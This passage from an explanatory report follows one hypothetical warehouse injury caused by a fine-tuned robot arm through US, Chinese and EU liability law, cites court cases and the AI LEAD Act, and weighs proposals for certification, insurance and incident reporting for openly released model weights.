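| University | Has few or no duties under the four laws | Probably pays nothing under the directive | When sponsorship makes a release commercial |
| Hardware seller | Has the same duties as the start-up | Probably pays on the same terms as the start-up | Whether promoting hardware makes free weights commercial |
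| API provider | Has AI Act duties if the model is general-purpose, without the open-source exemptions | Pays if the model was defective, including after an update | Who the importer is when the provider is abroad |
| Arm maker | Documents the arm for whoever completes the machine | Pays only if the arm was defective | – |
| Warehouse | Protects its workers; takes on a manufacturer's duties if it substantially modifies the machine | Depends on national law | When further fine-tuning is a substantial modification |

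Who released the weights matters most when the integrator can't pay in full. Suppose it has only €30,000. If the weights were defective and came from the start-up, the hardware seller or the API provider, Ana could claim the other €50,000 from that company, provided the court treats its release as commercial. If they came from an exempt university, she would have to rely on accident insurance or a claim against her employer. The directive allows member states to set up compensation funds for people in her position, but does not require them to.

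## The same injury in the United States and China, and proposals for dividing responsibility

Suppose Ana's accident had happened in the United States or China instead. As before, the integrator fine-tuned the start-up's free weights and left out a safety sensor, and the arm crushed her hand after a cleaner knocked the camera.

In both countries, work injury insurance would pay part of her losses regardless of who was at fault. It is harder to say who would pay the rest than in the European Union, where the law now clearly treats software as a product.

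### What workers' compensation covers

American employers generally have to carry workers' compensation insurance. Ana would not need to prove that the warehouse was careless, but in return she usually could not sue it. The benefits vary by state. Many states pay for all necessary treatment and about two-thirds of lost wages, up to a limit, and nothing for pain. If her losses came to $80,000, the payments might look like this:

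| Loss | Amount | Workers' compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Lost wages | $20,000 | $13,333 |
| Pain | $30,000 | $0 |
| Total | $80,000 | $43,333 |

Some states add a fixed sum for permanent damage to a hand. Ana could sue the integrator, the start-up and the arm's maker for the full $80,000, because the bar on lawsuits protects only her employer. If she won, the insurer could usually reclaim the $43,333, leaving her $36,667 better off than with the insurance alone, before legal fees.

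One current case involves a similar injury. Manufacturing Dive reports that a worker named Hinterdobler sued in 2025 after a Fanuc robot arm at Tesla's factory in Fremont, California, threw him to the floor and he lost consciousness. Tesla asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that workers' compensation was his only remedy. That argument would not protect a robot maker. Hinterdobler believes Tesla has video of the accident and says he has asked for it several times without success. Ana could also have trouble getting evidence, since much of it would belong to her employer.

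### Strict liability, negligence and sound components

State law governs most American claims over defective products. Under strict liability, a business that sells a defective product has to pay for the harm it causes, however careful the business was. For a design defect, many states require the injured person to show that a safer design was practical. Ana could point to a sensor that stops the arm when someone reaches in.

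Negligence means failing to take reasonable care, and it can apply to services as well as products. Safety standards help courts decide what reasonable care is. The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218:2025, whose American version is ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025. It covers risk assessment, protective measures and stopping functions. The standard is voluntary, but an integrator that never assessed what the arm would do when its camera moved would struggle to argue that it had taken reasonable care. OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, has no specific standard for robots.

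A supplier of a non-defective component is generally not liable just because someone else built a dangerous machine with it. The supplier can be liable if the component was defective and caused the harm, or if the supplier took a substantial part in integrating the component into the machine and that integration made the machine defective.

The arm's maker is therefore probably not liable, as in Europe. The start-up's liability depends on whether a general model that fails when the camera moves is defective or is a sound component that the integrator used badly. The start-up also sells support, and if its engineers advised the integrator to rely on one overhead camera, Ana could argue that they took part in the design. Helping users could then expose a start-up to more liability than publishing the weights and ignoring questions.

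### A robot program as a product

The closest American ruling is *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd* (2021), from the US District Court for the Western District of Michigan. Wanda Holbrook was a maintenance technician at a factory that made trailer hitches. Prodomax, an integrator, had built the factory's assembly line around Fanuc robots and divided it into sections. Opening the door to one section stopped only the robots in that section.

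In July 2015 Holbrook climbed over a lowered wall into a section that still had power. The sensors there apparently mistakenly registered a fixture as empty, since a part only had to shift four millimetres to cause this error. A robot from the next section then brought in a new part and crushed her head. Within hours, the line had new programming that stopped all the relevant sections when anyone opened a door.

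Holbrook's husband wanted to sue for ordinary negligence because Michigan caps damages in product cases, so he argued that the original program was not a product. The integrator argued that it was, and Judge Hala Jarbou agreed, reasoning that the program was an essential component of the assembly line and part of its design. The cap therefore applied, so classifying software as a product can also limit what victims recover.

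The integrator's other main argument was that it could not have foreseen how Holbrook misused the line. This failed because the integrator had installed the walls partly to stop people from climbing between sections. The ruling let the product claims continue but did not decide whether the integrator was liable. Fanuc had already left the case by agreement. Ana's integrator would have an even weaker misuse argument, because straightening a box is much more ordinary than climbing a wall.

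### Whether free weights are a product

A court that followed *Holbrook* could treat the fine-tuned weights as a component of the packing installation. But the law firm Faegre Drinker's *Software Liability* (2022) cautions that the ruling may be an outlier, since most courts had found that software was not a product. Michigan's definition is also unusually broad. The judge declined to follow a widely used definition from the American Law Institute, which covers commercially distributed physical property and other things that are similar enough. Weights released for free are not physical, and their distribution may not be commercial.

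More recent cases have moved in Ana's favour. *Product Liability and Safety* (Ulmer, Phillips and Walton, 2026) explains that courts increasingly ask whether a software feature works like part of a traditional product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a Florida judge let product claims over a chatbot go ahead only where they concerned its design, not the ideas it expressed. In March 2026 a jury found against Meta in a case about the design of its algorithm, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Built to Blame*.

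Those cases involved words and social media, where companies can argue they are being sued over speech. A robot arm's path is much more like the work of an ordinary machine part, so Ana's argument should be easier to make. But the question is still open, and the National Law Review expects appeals courts will have to settle it. OpenAI describes ChatGPT as a "software based service" in its own cases.

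The *Garcia* judge also let a claim continue against Google as a supplier of a component of the chatbot. The family alleged that Google had contributed technology and provided computing tailored to the chatbot company's needs. The chatbot company's use of similar technology that Google had made public would not have been enough to support the claim. This suggests that publishing a method, as Google did with RT-2, carries little risk of component liability. Weights are closer to a finished component than a paper is, but the ruling does not cover a company that offers them as a free download and has no other contact with the user.

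If a court decided that weights were not a product, Ana could still claim that the start-up had been negligent in its testing or warnings. She would then have to prove that the start-up had been careless and that better testing or a better warning would have saved her hand.

### What the AI LEAD Act would change

The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a bipartisan US Senate bill, would settle the main question by declaring AI systems products under federal law. It was still in committee in mid-2026, according to PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*, and will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

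The bill would make a developer strictly liable for a system that was defective and unreasonably dangerous when the developer distributed it. Someone who uses or operates the system (a "deployer") would take on the same liability by substantially modifying it in a way the developer neither authorised nor could reasonably have anticipated. A start-up that publishes weights for fine-tuning anticipates fine-tuning, so it would probably remain liable for defects in the original weights.

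The integrator would probably also count as a developer under the bill, which lists fine-tuning as part of a system's design and counts anyone who designs a system as a developer. If the integrator were only a deployer, a court would have to dismiss it from a claim under the bill if the developer was in the case and able to pay. Either way, Ana could still sue the integrator under state law.

Three other parts of the bill would matter to companies that build on free models:

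- If the developer is insolvent or beyond the reach of American courts, the deployer can be liable in its place. An integrator that used weights from a failed company could have to pay for that company's mistakes.
- Developers could not use contracts to waive users' rights or unreasonably limit their own liability. A deployer that paid for a developer's fault could claim the money back, which is the reverse of what NVIDIA's licences require.
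- Foreign developers would have to appoint an American agent before making a system available in the country. It's hard to see how this would work for a file that anyone can download from a foreign website.

The text does not exempt open-source or non-commercial releases, so a university that published the weights could be strictly liable. In Europe, the university would probably owe Ana nothing under the liability directive.

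### The accident in China

If Ana worked in Suzhou, China's work-injury insurance would pay first. Under a 2014 interpretation by the Supreme People's Court, she could also claim compensation from another company that caused the injury, and would keep her insurance benefits except for medical costs that company had already paid.

China's Civil Code lets an injured person claim from either the producer or the seller of a defective product without proving carelessness, and the integrator is both. If the producer or seller discovers the defect later, it must take measures such as warning users, stopping sales or recalling the product, although only a warning is possible for downloaded weights.

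The Product Quality Law, as amended in 2018, defines products as things processed or manufactured for sale. The installation easily fits this definition, but weights that the start-up gives away fit it poorly. The law also treats a product as defective if it fails to meet an applicable national or industry safety standard, so a technical standard can directly affect who has to pay.

China's standard for industrial robots, GB 11291, is based on ISO 10218 and would be the natural standard for Ana's arm. Standards for humanoids are at an earlier stage. In February 2026, a committee under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology presented a national framework of standards for humanoids and embodied AI, which includes a part on safety and ethics. A framework like this mostly sets out which standards the country needs, and does not itself set a required stopping distance or force limit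 for humanoids.

The liability rules in these two laws don't mention model weights, fine-tuning or open-source releases. They do not specify when an integrator's changes make a model its own product, or whether a developer that charges nothing is a producer. A Chinese court would have to settle these questions from general rules. Chinese officials have acted faster on cars, announcing rules for remote software updates because an update can hide a defect.

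### Certifying the finished robot

Several proposals would clarify responsibilities before an accident happens. The most detailed for robots is in *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025), which found no adequate way in American, British or EU policy to certify robots that can move between many tasks and places. The paper recommends that governments require safety tests and certification before public use, with stricter tests for riskier robots. Each robot would come with a description of its training, test results and intended setting, and the law could confine it to that setting.

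Certification would probably have prevented the injury to Ana's hand if it had covered the finished installation. A tester who moved the camera a few centimetres would have seen the arm reach for the wrong place. Certifying only the start-up's weights could have missed the problem, because the integrator changed them afterwards.

The cost would fall most heavily on small integrators. If a test costs $20,000, a company that sells 20 identical installations pays $1,000 for each, but a small integrator that builds one pays the full amount and may have to pay again after more fine-tuning. There are also too few people to run the tests. Perlo and colleagues think it is unrealistic to expect laboratories that check materials and locks to evaluate AI robots, and say few reliable benchmarks exist.

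Perlo and colleagues also propose "black boxes" that record a robot's sensor data in the minutes before an accident. Ana's lawyer could compare the recorded images with older ones and see that the camera had moved. The recordings would also capture workers, and Perlo and colleagues acknowledge this conflict with privacy.

On liability, they suggest naming a responsible company in advance, as Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does for self-driving cars. For the packing robot, the integrator would be the most sensible choice. They also suggest that policymakers decide when a manufacturer is liable for a robot's mistakes, for example when it trained the robot too little for its setting or did not offer a safety update.

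### Responsibility that follows control

In *Responsibility follows control*, Buytaert (2026) argues that whoever controlled a choice should answer for its results. Buytaert founded Drupal, a free program for building websites, and compares model developers to its volunteers. The volunteers are not responsible for a fraudulent website that someone builds with Drupal, but they are responsible for how they handle reports of security flaws.

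Under this principle, model creators would have duties about testing and release, distributors about the origin and integrity of files, and product builders about what the finished system can do. Applied to the warehouse, it divides the choices like this:

| Choice | Who controlled it |
|---|---|
| How many camera positions the original training covered | Start-up |
| What the documentation said about moved cameras | Start-up |
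| Which demonstrations to use for fine-tuning | Integrator |
| Whether to add a sensor that stops the arm | Integrator |
| Whether to check the camera after cleaning | Warehouse |

The principle is fair to the arm's maker, which controlled none of these choices. It also puts most of the responsibility on the integrator, whose sensor would have worked no matter what was wrong with the model.

The integrator controlled where the camera went, but may not have known that moving it slightly could redirect the arm. The start-up could have found this out with one set of tests and told everyone. The principle therefore needs to include a duty to share such information. Otherwise, small companies will be blamed for choices they had no good way to make.

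### Dividing the tasks along the chain

The non-profit Partnership on AI has worked out a division of responsibility for open models in general. *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, by Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, followed a workshop with GitHub in April 2024. It lists 15 measures and discusses which companies should carry them out. Under this division, the model's provider is mainly responsible for safety evaluations and for guidance to later developers. Those who adapt the model or build applications with it support the evaluations, and hosting sites can make the guidance easier to find.

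Ana's integrator both adapts the model and builds the application, so its 12 people would have two sets of tasks. Some of the measures, such as watermarks for AI-generated content, have no use in a packing robot. The guidance matters most, because if the start-up had published how the model performs when the camera is moved, and the hosting site had shown this next to the download button, the integrator would have had a clear reason to add a sensor.

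Srikumar and colleagues also separate deliberate misuse from reckless use by people who are misinformed or careless. The integrator belongs in the second group, so restrictions aimed at attackers would not have protected Ana. However, the division of responsibility is voluntary, and they acknowledge that when so many companies are involved, some responsibilities can end up with no one.

### Compulsory insurance and incident reports

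Ana gains little by suing the integrator if it can't pay. In 2020 the European Parliament proposed compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI, but the EU did not adopt it. Britain already has a version for self-driving cars, under which the insurer pays the victim and then recovers the money from whoever was at fault.

Suppose one packing robot in 200 causes an $80,000 injury each year. The expected cost is $400 per robot per year, so an insurer might charge $600. Even a small integrator could afford that premium, but a single uninsured claim could bankrupt it. The insurer would also have a reason to ask about the robot's sensors before setting the price.

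The policy would have to cover mistakes by the AI, because a law that required insurance but let insurers exclude those mistakes would not help Ana. Shaik (2026), in *Liability Allocation in Autonomous Industrial Systems*, describes a robot accident at a German car plant in which six parties denied liability, the insurer because its policy excluded "autonomous decision-making errors". The abstract doesn't name the plant or a court case, so this is better as an illustration than as evidence of how common such exclusions are.

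Insurers also need accident data to set prices, and developers need it to find faults. Partnership on AI's list includes channels for reporting incidents. American employers already have to tell OSHA about amputations and overnight hospital stays within 24 hours, but a crushed hand that needs neither can go unreported. The rules also do not require the employer to identify the AI model or checkpoint. If ten warehouses had similar accidents with robots running the same weights, the connection might go unnoticed. A useful report would identify the original checkpoint, the fine-tuning, the robot and the camera arrangement, and would go to the start-up as well as the government.

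### Would anyone still publish the weights?

The main objection to holding developers liable is that they would stop giving models away. Perlo and colleagues warn that strict reliance on product liability could deter manufacturers from making useful robots, because they can't predict how courts will apply old rules to autonomous machines. Developers who publish free weights would find their liability even harder to predict, because they can't monitor how the weights are used.

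Suppose 2,000 robots run on one free model and cause two injuries a year, each leading to an $80,000 claim, and courts make the model's publisher pay a quarter of each claim. The publisher would pay $40,000 a year. A university earns nothing from the model and might well decide not to publish the next one. A chip company that made $500 from the computer in each robot would have earned $1 million and would probably keep publishing models.

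The table applies the same questions to each company or institution that might have to pay Ana:

| Who is liable | Could it have prevented the injury? | Could it pay? | Would it continue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrator | Yes, with a sensor or better tests | Only with insurance | Probably, at a higher price |
| Start-up | Partly, with broader training or a specific warning | Perhaps, if it is insured | Only if support earns enough |
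| University | Partly, in the same ways | Probably, but at the expense of research | Perhaps not |
| Hardware seller | Partly, in the same ways | Easily | Probably |

Strict liability for every publisher would therefore tend to limit the release of free models to large companies that profit from them in other ways. This would be a loss, because university releases such as OpenVLA let outsiders study how robot models fail.

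Complete immunity for the developer, by contrast, leaves small integrators with risks they can't assess, since they usually can't see all the training data and can't afford thousands of tests. If 100 integrators use the same weights, it is wasteful for each of them to discover separately that the model is sensitive to camera position. The developer can test this once, but has less reason to do so if the law protects it regardless of what it publishes.

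A reasonable compromise would make the integrator strictly liable for the finished machine and require it to carry insurance. Non-commercial publishers would be liable only if they failed to run basic tests, hid known weaknesses or ignored later reports of faults. Companies that profit from a release could face stricter rules. The AI LEAD Act includes a duty to warn about risks a developer should have foreseen, and that duty could apply to free releases without the bill's strict liability.

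Publishers might protect themselves with long lists of vague warnings, so courts would have to give specific warnings much more weight.
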